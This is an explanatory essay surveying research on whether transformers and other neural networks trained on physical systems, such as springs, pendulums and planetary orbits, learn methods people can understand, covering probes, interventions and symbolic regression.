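# Do neural networks that model physical systems learn methods people can understand?

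## What it means for a network to have a method

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted using examples, not from rules a programmer wrote. Researchers train networks on recordings or simulations of physical systems, from a mass on a spring to the global atmosphere, and the networks often predict what happens next very accurately. Their accuracy doesn't show how they make those predictions. A network might contain Newton's laws in some form, a procedure from a numerical analysis textbook, or something nobody has written down.

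In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) ask whether transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, model systems with interpretable analytical solutions or create "alien physics" that people would struggle to decipher. These options are a little too narrow, since a method can be well known without being an analytical solution. Kantamneni and colleagues themselves looked for numerical methods in networks trained on an oscillating spring.

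### One falling ball, three forecasts

The state of a physical system is the list of numbers that, together with the laws of motion, determines what the system does next. For a ball falling without air resistance, the state is its height h and its velocity v. A differential equation gives how fast the state changes. For the ball, dh/dt = v and dv/dt = −g, where g, the acceleration due to gravity, is about 9.8 metres per second squared near the ground.

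An analytical solution is a formula that gives the state at any time directly, without computing the states in between. For the ball it is h(t) = h₀ + v₀t − ½gt², where h₀ and v₀ are the starting height and velocity. A ball released from 20 metres is at 15.1 metres after one second.

A numerical method computes each state from earlier ones. The simplest, Euler's method, treats the velocity as constant over a short interval Δt. The new height is h + vΔt, and the new velocity is v − gΔt. With ten steps of 0.1 seconds, the ball ends up at 15.59 metres, about half a metre too high. With a hundred steps of 0.01 seconds, it ends up at 15.15. Energy per kilogram, ½v² + gh, is a conserved quantity, meaning that it stays constant as the system evolves, but in the ten-step calculation it grows by more than 2 per cent. Physicists accept such errors because most differential equations have no usable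 analytical solution.

A purely statistical forecast uses no equation of motion. One version searches a library of recorded falls for the stretch that most resembles the latest observations, then gives what followed that stretch as its forecast. With a large enough library this can be very accurate, although no value for g appears in the procedure.

### Layers, hidden states and attention

A neural network is a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple non-linear function (such as replacing negative values with zero) and passes the new list on. The list at any layer between input and output is called a hidden state. Training starts from random weights. The training program compares the network's predictions with what happened, usually by averaging the squared errors, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces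 the error. If two methods give equal errors, this procedure does not directly favour either. Which one the network learns then depends on the random start and on the network's inductive bias, the kind of solution a learning system tends towards when the data allow several.

A transformer is a network that processes sequences, such as the heights of a ball at successive instants. At each point in the sequence, a mechanism called attention computes a weight for each earlier point and brings in a weighted mixture of their contents. Further layers do arithmetic on the result. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) built a simplified transformer that separates these two jobs, which ordinary transformers mix. Its attention only fetches earlier values, such as the one a single step back, while small sub-networks and a final weighted sum do the arithmetic. The earlier observations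 a network can use when it makes a prediction are its context. A few heights of a ball on an unnamed planet are enough context to work out the local gravity, though a given network may not do so.

Kantamneni and colleagues describe a network's method by writing the output as a function of the input and an intermediate, a quantity that the computation uses but that is neither input nor output. A network that sees only heights must produce the velocity as an intermediate to use Euler's method, but not to use the library of falls. A claim about a network's method is therefore a claim about what its hidden states contain and how later layers use it.

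### Familiar, interpretable, and good outside the training data

Saying that a network has "learned the physics" can mean three things. First, its method may be familiar, meaning that physicists, numerical analysts or statisticians already knew it. Second, the method may be interpretable, meaning that someone can describe it compactly and use the description to predict what the network will do when they change its inputs or internal values. A method is opaque if nobody has found such a description, so an opaque method may later become interpretable. Third, the method may work out-of-distribution, meaning on data unlike the training data.

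The clearest example of a network learning a method that was new to people but that they could understand comes from arithmetic. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to add numbers modulo 59, as a clock adds hours modulo 12. Some networks used the "Clock" procedure, already described by earlier researchers, which places each number at an angle on a circle and adds the angles. Others used a "Pizza" procedure that nobody had described before, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle and determines which slice of the disc it falls in. If a network uses the Pizza procedure, the correct answer should get its lowest scores when the two numbers sit on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then near the centre, where all the slices meet. When Zhong and colleagues reduced one such network to a single circle,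 the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in its output scores, compared with about 75 per cent for the Clock formula.

Inductive bias seems to have determined which procedure each network learned. Adding angles requires multiplication, which attention can supply, while the Pizza procedure needs only absolute values, which ordinary layers compute easily. But whether the networks use different methods depends partly on how closely one looks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that, at a more abstract level, both kinds of network carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, a familiar result that recovers a number from its remainders after several divisions.

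A method can also be familiar and interpretable yet fail on new data. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video generators on simulated scenes of objects moving and colliding in two dimensions. The models did well on motion like that in the training set but failed on other motion. Kang and colleagues attribute the failure to imitation of the closest training example, with colour counting most in the match, followed by size, velocity and shape. Like the library of falls, this is a nearest-match forecast, a method that statisticians have long used and that can be described in one sentence. Some other statistical methods do work on new data. *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context* (2026) reports small transformers that forecast systems absent from their training.

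More recent video models seem to do better than the ones Kang and colleagues tested. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted six of them to predict how a hanging lamp swings when an earthquake shakes the ceiling. Given two seconds of earlier motion, five of the six reproduced the lengthening of a pendulum's period as its swings grow wider, although this effect made up only 0.74 per cent of the swing's squared displacement in the training videos. Li and colleagues count a law as learned when the predicted response obeys it on unseen cases, "whatever its form inside the model". That standard is reasonable for someone who only wants forecasts, but it doesn't show what method the model uses.

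### Why accurate prediction does not identify the method

Suppose a network sees the heights of a falling ball at equal intervals and predicts the next one. Write hₙ for the latest height, hₙ₋₁ for the one before, and so on. Near the ground, both of these rules are exact:

- hₙ₊₁ = 2hₙ − hₙ₋₁ − gΔt², with Earth's g stored as a constant
- hₙ₊₁ = 3hₙ − 3hₙ₋₁ + hₙ₋₂, which contains no g, because the three earlier heights already reveal the acceleration

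No test on data from Earth, however large, can show which rule a network uses. On the Moon, the rule with the stored constant is off by about 8 centimetres at each step of a tenth of a second, while the rule without it is still exact.

*Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models from Imposed Structure* (2026) describes black-box networks trained only on positively charged particles in an external field, where every orbit turned the same way. The networks learned the direction of turning as a general fact about motion, not as a consequence of the charge. Given negatively charged particles, they still predicted the old direction and did worse than chance.

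Testing a network under new conditions can't distinguish between rules that always give the same answer. Kantamneni and colleagues give a small example in which a network has learned that y is proportional to x, sees one pair (x₁, y₁), and must predict y₂ from x₂. It can compute y₁/x₁ and multiply by x₂, or compute x₂/x₁ and multiply by y₁. Only the first method computes the constant of proportionality, y₁/x₁. Zhang and colleagues deliberately produced a pair of equivalent rules. Their simplified transformer usually solved a spring task with the recurrence yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ, where x is the input and y the output. When they hid the two latest outputs, it used yₜ = −yₜ₋₃ + xₜ + xₜ₋₁ instead, which follows from the usual recurrence by substitution.

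He, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Same behavior, different mechanism* that for every recurrent network (one that feeds its state back into itself) and any chosen delay, there is a network without feedback that has the same input–output behaviour at that delay. Trials that only set inputs and read outputs at that delay cannot tell the two apart, however many are run. Mechanisms can also vary among trained networks. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a running count was odd or even. All 30 reached 100 per cent accuracy, but the smallest group of units that carried the answer had two members in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

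Training is not guaranteed to find the shortest version of a law either. In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) gave a network 172 candidate terms for building an equation of motion for a mass on a spring. One term would have been enough, since in suitable units the acceleration is minus the position. The trained network reproduced the oscillation's frequency and amplitude, but it gave significant weight to about 42 terms. Most of the important terms rose and fell together, so much of the surplus probably repeats the same law, but a reader would not recognise that law in the raw equation.

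*LAWFUL* (Chen, Parker and Arora, 2026) separates three claims: that a network has learned a law, that its internal computation uses the law, and that this is true wherever the law holds. Accuracy on a test set does not establish any of these claims.

### Tools for looking inside

A linear probe tests whether a network's hidden state contains a given quantity, such as a ball's velocity. The researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the hidden state each time, and fits a weighted sum of its numbers to the quantity. R² measures the share of the quantity's variation that the weighted sum explains, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A high R² on fresh inputs shows that the quantity can be decoded from the hidden state, but not that the network uses it. The encoding may be a by-product that no later layer uses, and experiments have found that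 energy can be decodable without being used. A low R² doesn't rule the quantity out either, because the network may store it in a nonlinear form, such as its square. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore also fitted probes to powers of the quantity.

An intervention tests whether a network uses a quantity. The researcher changes a hidden state and checks whether the output responds as the proposed method predicts. Often the replacement comes from a second run. For example, the researcher can take the numbers thought to carry velocity from a run with a fast ball, insert them into a run with a slow one, and see whether the predicted ball speeds up by the right amount. Chen and colleagues pass the change through the suspected components alone, and then through everything except them. Interventions give the strongest evidence available that a network uses a quantity, but they may not single out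 one algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) compared two candidate algorithms with a tiny network trained on a single logical operation, and both passed the interventions perfectly. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also finds multiple valid explanations in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. One response, which Méloux and colleagues discuss, is to stop requiring a unique explanation and ask only that an explanation let people predict and steer the network.

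Symbolic regression is an automated search for a short formula that fits given numbers. A typical program starts with random combinations of permitted operations, such as addition and multiplication, keeps the short ones that fit well, and alters and recombines them over many rounds. Researchers can apply it to a network's final outputs or to one component inside the network. The formula describes a step of the network's own computation only if it was fitted to a component, and even then it may hold only over the range of values sampled. The search cannot find a formula that needs an operation missing from its list, and it becomes much slower as the number of inputs grows. It also needs variables that each represent one quantity. Ordinary networks seldom provide these because they tend to store several quantities in overlapping directions of one hidden state, which is called superposition.

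Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite each hidden state of the original network as a sum of a few items, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at which inputs activate it. Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder does not require them to guess in advance which quantity to look for. But *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) notes that different random seeds and dictionary sizes yield materially different features from the same hidden states. Even a plausible name for a feature is therefore best treated as a hypothesis to test by intervention.

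In an out-of-distribution test, the researcher trains the network on one range of masses, speeds or gravities and tests it on another, without examining or changing its internals. Such a test can eliminate any method that depends on the training range, just as testing with the Moon's gravity eliminates the rule with Earth's gravity built in. Passing does not show which of the remaining methods the network uses, and a test only slightly outside the training range may eliminate very little. Failures also need careful interpretation. One of the video models that Li and colleagues tested left a lamp hanging motionless at 60 degrees when given a single frame, but swung it correctly when given two seconds of earlier motion ending in the same position. The model failed the first time because it lacked a reading of the lamp's state, not because it lacked the law of the pendulum.

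## A mass on a spring

A mass on a spring is one of the simplest systems in which the force changes as the object moves. The further the mass is from its resting point, the harder the spring pulls it back. Write x for the distance from the resting point and v for the velocity. The equation of motion is

d²x/dt² + 2γ dx/dt + ω²x = 0

Here ω sets how fast the mass oscillates, and γ sets how quickly friction damps the oscillation. Physicists call this system the simple harmonic oscillator, and the same equation describes the small swings of a pendulum.

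In May 2024, Kantamneni and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the oscillator's next position and velocity, then searched the transformers' hidden states for the method behind the predictions. They concluded that the networks probably use the matrix exponential, a numerical method that is exact for this system. The evidence that the networks compute a particular matrix is fairly strong for a spring without friction and much weaker for a spring with friction. Even without friction, the evidence doesn't show whether the networks solve an equation or fit a regression.

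### Three ways to take one step

The equation of motion splits into two parts, dx/dt = v and dv/dt = −ω²x − 2γv. Both right-hand sides are weighted sums of x and v, so the law is du/dt = Au, where u is the state (x, v) and A is the 2×2 matrix of weights, with rows (0, 1) and (−ω², −2γ).

Kantamneni and colleagues considered three methods for getting from one state, uₙ, to the next, uₙ₊₁, a time Δt later:

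- A linear multistep method combines several recent states with their rates of change, which A supplies. Euler's method is the simplest case.
- A Taylor expansion uses only the latest state and adds a series of corrections: uₙ₊₁ = uₙ + (AΔt)uₙ + (AΔt)²uₙ/2 + (AΔt)³uₙ/6, and so on up to a chosen order.
- The matrix exponential method adds up the entire infinite series. The sum is another 2×2 matrix, written e^(AΔt), and uₙ₊₁ = e^(AΔt)uₙ is exact however long the step.

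Without friction, multiplying by e^(AΔt) amounts to this:

- xₙ₊₁ = cos(ωΔt) xₙ + sin(ωΔt) vₙ/ω
- vₙ₊₁ = −ω sin(ωΔt) xₙ + cos(ωΔt) vₙ

These two lines are also the analytical solution, restarted from each new observation, so there is little distinction here between analytical and numerical methods. Kantamneni and colleagues thought a transformer was unlikely to use the analytical solution and did not include it among their candidates.

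With ω = 1, a mass released from rest at x = 1 reaches the state (0.5, −0.866) after a step of π/3, a sixth of a full oscillation. A third-order Taylor expansion comes close, giving (0.452, −0.856). Euler's method gives (1, −1.047), with the position unchanged because the velocity was zero at the start of the step. The Adams–Bashforth formula, a common two-step method, also needs the state one step before release, (0.5, 0.866) on the same oscillation, and gives (0.547, −1.309). The approximations get much worse as the step grows. After one full oscillation the mass should return to (1, 0), but the third-order expansion puts it at (−18.7, 35.1).

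A multistep method needs the matrix AΔt as an intermediate value, a Taylor expansion needs powers of that matrix, and the matrix exponential method needs e^(AΔt). A network that uses one of these methods should therefore have the corresponding matrix somewhere in its hidden states.

### Four criteria from a simpler task

To decide what would count as evidence, Kantamneni and colleagues began with an easier problem. They gave transformers pairs of numbers related by y = wx, with a different w for each series, and trained them to predict the next y from the next x. The task is close to the spring, since the acceleration of a mass on a frictionless spring is also a constant times its position. The obvious intermediate is w. They trained 25 networks, with one to five layers and hidden states of 2 to 32 numbers, and arrived at four criteria for saying that a network uses a method:

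1. Its hidden states encode the method's intermediate.
2. Predictions are better where the encoding is better.
3. The intermediate explains almost all the variation in some hidden state.
4. Changing the intermediate inside the network changes the output as the method predicts.

The first two criteria are correlational. For the third, they reversed the usual probe and predicted the hidden state from the intermediate. They count a good fit as weak causal evidence, because it would be odd for a network to devote much of a hidden state to a number it never uses. Only the fourth criterion involves an intervention, and they count meeting it as strong causal evidence.

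The larger networks usually encoded w, mostly in linear form, and the smaller ones often did not encode it at all. For the intervention, Kantamneni and colleagues rebuilt hidden states as if w were 0.5 in every series and checked whether the outputs were half the inputs. This worked fully in 4 of the 25 networks, partly in 5 and not at all in 16. Some of the partial successes occurred because the network stored w², which is the same for w = 0.5 and w = −0.5, so the outputs fitted both values.

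The strongest of the four tests failed in most networks, even on a problem with one obvious intermediate. A failure is hard to interpret, because the network may use another method or the probe may have captured the encoding badly. A success is more informative, but only if no other method shares the intermediate, which Kantamneni and colleagues also require.

### Springs without friction

The main experiment used 5,000 simulated springs without friction and networks of the same 25 sizes. Each spring had its own frequency, starting state and time step, which could be anything up to a full oscillation. The networks received 65 successive positions and velocities as plain numbers. They predicted the next state accurately, even for frequencies outside the training range, and did better with more context. They must therefore have been extracting some property of each spring from the earlier observations.

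The table gives the results that Kantamneni and colleagues report for each method. The first number in each cell is for springs without friction and the second for springs with friction.

| | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest R² when probing for the method's matrix | 0.66 / 0.51 | 0.67 / 0.25 | 0.84 / 0.54 |
| Correlation between encoding and accuracy | 0.73 / 0.44 | 0.74 / 0.39 | 0.89 / 0.44 |
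| Highest share of a hidden state's variation explained | 0.42 / 0.15 | 0.53 / 0.11 | 0.78 / 0.16 |
| Share of networks in which the intervention beat guessing | 0.44 / none given | 0.44 / none given | 0.72 / none given |

For a spring without friction, the matrix exponential, e^(AΔt), scores best on every criterion. For the intervention, Kantamneni and colleagues replaced a hidden state with one rebuilt from the matrix alone and checked whether the network could still predict the spring's motion. With e^(AΔt), 18 of the 25 networks did better than guessing, and the errors were about ten times smaller than with the other two matrices. They also built hidden states from matrices with a different time step or frequency, to see whether the output would follow the altered spring. The matrix exponential again worked best, even in the network that had seemed most favourable to the other two methods.

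Doing better than guessing, which here means always predicting the dataset's average, is a weak standard. The two methods that Kantamneni and colleagues think the networks do not use also met it, in 11 of 25 networks each. They attribute this to the three matrices being related, since e^(AΔt) is a sum of powers of AΔt. To check, they generated artificial hidden states from e^(AΔt) alone. Probes found the other two matrices in these states about as well as in the real networks. The multistep and Taylor matrices can therefore appear as decodable by-products in a network that uses neither method.

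The networks' accuracy across the range of time steps also favours the matrix exponential over low-order approximations. A network that used a third-order expansion would make enormous errors on the longer steps, as the full-oscillation example shows. The probes and interventions further show that many of the networks represent a matrix for the given spring and use it in the prediction.

### Springs with friction

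This evidence is much weaker when there is friction. The matrix exponential explains at most 16 per cent of the variation in a hidden state, compared with 78 per cent without friction, and the multistep method explains almost as much. All three methods together explain less than a quarter of the variation. Kantamneni and colleagues are therefore cautious about how general their finding is, and they offer three possible reasons for the weaker result.

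The first is that the networks use a method, known or new, that was not on the list. For the springs with friction, Kantamneni and colleagues cut the longest time step to a thirteenth of an oscillation so that the motion would not die away too soon. Crude methods are accurate enough at such short steps. Even at the longest step, a third-order expansion for a frictionless spring released at x = 1 gives the next position with an error of only about 0.002.

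The second possible reason is that the mass comes to rest, so later predictions need less precision. Consistent with this, the encodings fade as the context grows, but they don't without friction. The third is that friction makes the matrices harder to encode, because more of their entries vary independently. But e^(AΔt) only goes from three distinct entries to four, which seems too small a change to explain such a large drop.

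Because friction and short steps were introduced together, the results can't show which of them mattered. Testing frictionless springs with equally short steps would help separate their effects. The method these networks use for a spring with friction is not yet understood.

One result with friction does give some evidence about the method. A transformer trained only on springs that oscillate as they slow down could also predict springs with so much friction that they never oscillate. The analytical formulas for the two cases differ, since the first contains sines and cosines and the second only exponentials. Kantamneni and colleagues infer that the network uses a numerical method common to both. But a regression would also generalize from one case to the other.

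The journal version of *How Do Transformers Model Physics?* (Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark, November 2024) gives the same figures and the same warning about friction. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication since. Later work has examined simpler networks, where researchers can work out the mathematics in full.

### A solver or a regression?

The matrix e^(AΔt) is also called the transition matrix because it turns each state into the next. A physics solver would compute it by estimating ω and Δt, forming AΔt and taking the exponential, but there is a much more direct way to get it that uses no physics.

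Suppose three successive states of the example spring are (1, 0), (0.5, −0.866) and (−0.5, −0.866). We want a matrix M that turns the first into the second and the second into the third. The first condition makes the first column of M (0.5, −0.866), and the second then makes the other column (0.866, 0.5). This matrix is e^(AΔt), and we found it without using the frequency, the differential equation or the fact that the states came from a spring. With more states, or with noisy ones, a statistician would choose the M that minimizes the squared errors, which is ordinary linear regression of each state on the one before.

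The intermediate is therefore not unique to the matrix exponential method. A network that fits a regression would encode the same matrix, predict better when it encoded the matrix better, and respond in the same way when someone replaced the matrix. Both explanations also predict the same output for the altered time steps, because Kantamneni and colleagues turned each new time step into a new matrix before inserting it.

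Their by-product test even counts slightly against a solver. A solver must compute AΔt, or something equivalent, before taking the exponential, but the traces of AΔt in the real networks were about as strong as expected if the hidden states contained only the final matrix. This result is not decisive, because a network could store ω and Δt in a form that linear probes miss.

Evidence that transformers can learn such a regression without any physics had already appeared in February 2024, in *How do Transformers Perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?* by Sander, Giryes and colleagues. They studied sequences in which each state is a matrix W times the one before, and drew a new W at random for every sequence from matrices that preserve length, such as rotations. Their networks were simplified transformers without softmax, the function that normally turns attention scores into positive weights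 that sum to one. Under some restrictions on the matrices and the network's weights, they proved that the best one-layer network estimates W from the context and then applies it to the latest state. When each input contains both the current and the previous state, the estimate is one step of gradient descent, starting from zero, on the squared error of the regression.

This does not show that the spring networks work the same way, since they were deeper and had parts that the simplified ones lacked. In experiments by Sander and colleagues, simplified networks with more than three layers did far worse than the same number of gradient descent steps, while a full transformer did better than gradient descent. A full transformer must therefore make its estimate some other way, and nobody has shown how it does so for the spring. Depth also seems to matter. *In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical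 Systems with Transformers* (2025) proves that transformers whose depth grows logarithmically can predict linear systems well as the context gets longer, and gives a lower bound suggesting that a single layer without softmax cannot.

Testing the networks on sequences that no spring could produce could help tell a solver from a regression. Suppose the position halves and the velocity doubles at every step. A regression on successive states would predict this correctly after three observations, while a network that can only build matrices for springs would get it wrong. Success would be good evidence for a regression, but failure would be harder to interpret, because networks often fail on unfamiliar data for other reasons.

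Both methods are familiar, one from numerical analysis and the other from statistics. For springs without friction, it is therefore safer to say that the networks use a known method than that they use a method for solving differential equations.

### A rule that needs only positions

There is yet another way to predict the spring, and it uses neither the velocity nor the full matrix. One step forward from the current state, a frictionless spring is at x cos(ωΔt) + (v/ω) sin(ωΔt). One step back, it was at x cos(ωΔt) − (v/ω) sin(ωΔt). Adding the two removes the velocity and leaves 2cos(ωΔt) times the current position. Rearranged, this is

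xₙ₊₁ = 2cos(ωΔt) xₙ − xₙ₋₁

The rule is exact for any time step. In the example, ωΔt is π/3 and 2cos(ωΔt) is 1, so each position is the previous one minus the one before that: 0.5, 1, 0.5, −0.5 and so on. Apart from the outside push, this is the recurrence that the simplified transformer of Zhang and colleagues usually used for its spring. Statisticians call a rule like this an autoregressive model. The rule is not one of the three candidates, because a linear multistep method has fixed weights on the earlier states, while this rule's weight on the latest position depends on the spring.

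The two diagonal entries of e^(AΔt) are both cos(ωΔt), so their sum is 2cos(ωΔt). A probe for the matrix would therefore find half of its entries in a network that used only the recurrence. The 2024 networks don't need the recurrence because their input includes velocities, but they could still learn it. An intervention could distinguish the two methods by changing only the second-latest state while holding the network's estimate of the spring fixed. The prediction should change if the network uses the recurrence, but not if it multiplies the latest state by a matrix.

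Sander and colleagues found a version of this rule in their simplified transformers. When the states evolve by rotation and each input contains only the current state, the best network applies the trigonometric identity 2cosθ R(θ) − I = R(2θ), where R(θ) is a rotation by the angle θ and I leaves a state unchanged. Applied to the second-latest state, the identity gives the next state as 2cosθ times the latest state, minus the second-latest. The motion of a frictionless spring is such a rotation if one measures velocity in units that make ω equal to 1.

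In the two-dimensional case, attention can produce every part of this formula. It scores a pair of states by how closely their directions match. Two states of unit length separated by an angle θ score cosθ, and the second-latest state compared with itself scores 1. The network learns to multiply the first score by 2 and the second by −1, based on position in the sequence, and uses the results, 2cosθ and −1, to weight the two states.

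Small details of the task can affect which of several equivalent rules a network learns. In *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that transformers trained on sequences of whole numbers often learned a shorter equivalent rule before, or instead of, the one that generated the data.

### One attention head and the minus sign

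The last term of the position rule is negative, which makes the rule hard to compute with ordinary attention. Each attention head computes one set of softmax weights. Because these weights are positive and sum to one, the head can only form a weighted average of earlier inputs. A later output weight can scale that average or reverse its sign, but it does so for all the inputs at once, so the head cannot add one position and subtract another.

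Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues tested this in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (December 2025). They reduced a transformer to little more than a single attention head and trained it to predict the motion of one lightly damped spring from its last two positions, measured 25 times a second. Light friction barely changes the rule, and the weight on the older position is still negative. The head can succeed only if the weight on the latest position is also negative.

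This was true of the stiffer of two springs, with a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre and about 7.1 oscillations a second. The two weights in its rule are about −0.4 and −0.98, which the head can match with attention weights of about 0.3 and 0.7 and an output weight of about −1.4. The trained network reproduced this spring's motion well. For the softer spring, with a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, the weights in the rule are about 1.24 and −0.98. The network's predictions still went up and down, but their frequency spectrum had no clear peak at the spring's natural frequency.

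The sampling rate contributes as much to the difference between the two springs as their stiffness does. The stiff spring completed more than a quarter of an oscillation between measurements, which makes cos(ωΔt) negative, while the soft spring completed only about a seventh. If the stiff spring were measured 50 times a second, it would also need one positive and one negative weight, which would make the problem harder for this network.

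Duthé and colleagues later revised the paper and limited the claim to a single head working alone. They added a network with two heads, which reproduced the soft spring. Its output weights were 1.087 for one head and −1.244 for the other, so one weighted average was subtracted from the other. Two other standard parts of a transformer also help:

- The residual connection, which Duthé and colleagues had switched off, adds the latest input directly to the head's output. The latest position can then have a positive weight while the head contributes a negative one.
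- The feed-forward layers, which process each position in the sequence separately, can combine their inputs in nonlinear ways that a weighted average does not allow.

The networks in the 2024 study also had only one head per layer, but they could still succeed because they received velocities as well as positions, so they could predict without subtracting an earlier position. Apart from the single head and the lack of layer normalisation, a step that rescales hidden states, they were GPT-style transformers.

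Even a single head can partly get around the restriction. In a February 2026 blog post, *Physics 1 -- Attention can't exactly simulate uniform linear motion*, Ziming Liu, who also co-wrote the 2024 study, examined an even simpler motion. An object moving at constant speed follows xₙ₊₁ = 2xₙ − xₙ₋₁, which is the spring's rule without the spring force. A one-layer network with a single head learned to predict this motion with a mean squared error of about 0.001, though this took some luck with the random initialization.

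An attention head can approximate the rule because its weights can vary with the input. With fixed weights, it could not represent the rule at all. The weight on the mass's latest position rose almost linearly with that position. Each weight also multiplies a fixed number that marks the place in the sequence, so a change in the weights adds a term proportional to the mass's position, and that term can have either sign. For small inputs, the result was close to 0.088 × (2xₙ − xₙ₋₁), which a final rescaling turns into the right answer. For larger inputs, the approximation breaks down.

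An ordinary transformer layer with two attention heads can compute 2xₙ − xₙ₋₁ exactly, although training may not find this solution. If one head gives the latest position a weight of 0.75 and the earlier one 0.25, and the other head does the reverse, then 3.5 times the first result minus 2.5 times the second equals 2xₙ − xₙ₋₁. This casts doubt on Liu's suspicion that more layers would improve the approximation without ever making it exact, and on Liu's conclusion that real "AI Physicists" will need something other than transformers.

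Duthé and colleagues also tried two masses joined by springs. The full state now has four numbers: two positions and two velocities. Given both positions at three successive times, a single head recovered both of the system's natural frequencies. Given only the first mass's position, it failed with three measurements but succeeded with four. An exact rule for one mass also needs four past positions, because the earlier positions have to make up for the parts of the state that the network is not given.

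All these experiments test predictions one step ahead. Errors can look different when a network has to continue from its own predictions. In a second post, *Physics 2 -- Transformers fail to maintain physical cosistency for circular motion*, Liu trained transformers on points moving round a circle at a fixed rate. A frictionless spring follows the same motion when its velocity is plotted against its position in suitable units. The networks received each coordinate as one of a fixed set of symbols, not as a number. Given ten true points, the larger networks continued the motion correctly for a few steps. Then their points stayed close to the circle but began to jump around it.

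A network that multiplied each state by a slightly wrong rotation matrix would gradually run ahead or fall behind, not jump. So these networks do not seem to apply one steady transition matrix over long runs, at least with coordinates in this form. Liu's runs were also up to twice as long as the training sequences, so some of the jumping may come from the unfamiliar length.

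## Planets orbiting a star

Astronomers have long had two ways to predict where a planet will be. In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler described orbits with three rules. Each planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and the line joining the two sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Across planets, the square of the orbital period is proportional to the cube of the semi-major axis, which is half the ellipse's longest diameter. Later that century, Isaac Newton traced all three rules to a force, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

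A network could predict a planet's path around a star by fitting an ellipse or by calculating the gravitational force. Both methods give the same path, so accurate predictions don't show which one, if either, the network uses. Since 2025, three groups of researchers have examined transformers trained on simulated orbits. The first found no sign of Newton's law, the second found ellipses instead of the forces it had expected, and the third found forces. These results conflict less than they seem to. Networks given a long stretch of an orbit can contain both very precise ellipse parameters and a rougher estimate of the force, but nobody has yet shown which of these they use.

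### Accurate orbits and five wrong laws

Keyon Vafa, Peter Chang, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan, of Harvard and MIT, presented the first of these studies in July 2025. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, or adjustable weights, on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. The data gave every planet's x and y coordinates at intervals of either a week or six months, with a marker at the start to show which. They divided each axis, which ran from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun), into 7,000 bins and gave the network a separate symbol, or token, for each bin instead of ordinary numbers. The training set contained 20 billion tokens.

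The network predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999. One step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a forecast in which the planet does not move. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

A model can reach this accuracy without using Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues generated the data by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at any time, and ignored the planets' pull on one another. Every planet in the training set therefore stayed on a fixed ellipse, and Kepler's rules would have been enough to predict its motion exactly.

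To find out what the network had learned beyond accurate prediction, Vafa and colleagues developed a test called the inductive bias probe. Despite the name, it works quite differently from a linear probe, because it retrains the network on a new task. A few examples are never enough to determine a function, so the network has to fill in the rest, and the way it does so shows which solutions it tends towards. For orbits, the test had four steps:

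1. Choose the state that Newtonian mechanics uses, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Make 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. In each dataset, the output is a different random weighted sum of the numbers in the state.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset, which means continuing its training on the new task.
4. Compare each copy's outputs on other orbits with those of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state.

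If the network extrapolates from the Newtonian state, it should give similar outputs for orbits that have similar outputs from the oracle. Its outputs for such orbits often differed, even when the orbits were in very similar states. It also gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states.

Vafa and colleagues then studied one function of the state, the gravitational force. They fine-tuned the network on the eight planets of our solar system, giving it the true force for 1 per cent of the observations. It predicted the force poorly for the rest. They also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in about 9,000 varied systems of one star and one planet, and used symbolic regression to look for a formula that fit its predictions. They ran the search on five samples, which they called galaxies, and got five different formulas, three of which did not include the distance between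 star and planet. One formula was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)).

As a control, they made the same predictions with a nearest-neighbour lookup that received the true masses, positions and velocities. Symbolic regression then recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the force labels and the search method were good enough to reveal the law when the predictions came from the true state.

All five samples came from the same test set and the same fine-tuned network, so a single function produced all the predictions. The five formulas therefore do not show that the network contains five laws. When no short formula fits well, a symbolic search tends to fit chance features of the sample, so it returns a different formula for each one. The safer conclusion is that the network's force predictions followed no short law in the masses and the distance.

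The control also had an advantage. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, but the force on the planet does depend on its mass, so no network could work out the force from the positions alone. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data, which left only the distance to vary within a system. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. The search then gave F ∝ m₁/exp(r), which is still wrong.

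Vafa and colleagues set a demanding standard for having a "world model". In *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), an MIT news article about the work, Vafa points out that Kepler and Newton both had models that worked very well on one task, but adds, "What Newton offered was ideas that were able to generalize to new tasks." By this standard, a network must use the force when it learns something new, not just contain it somewhere in its hidden states.

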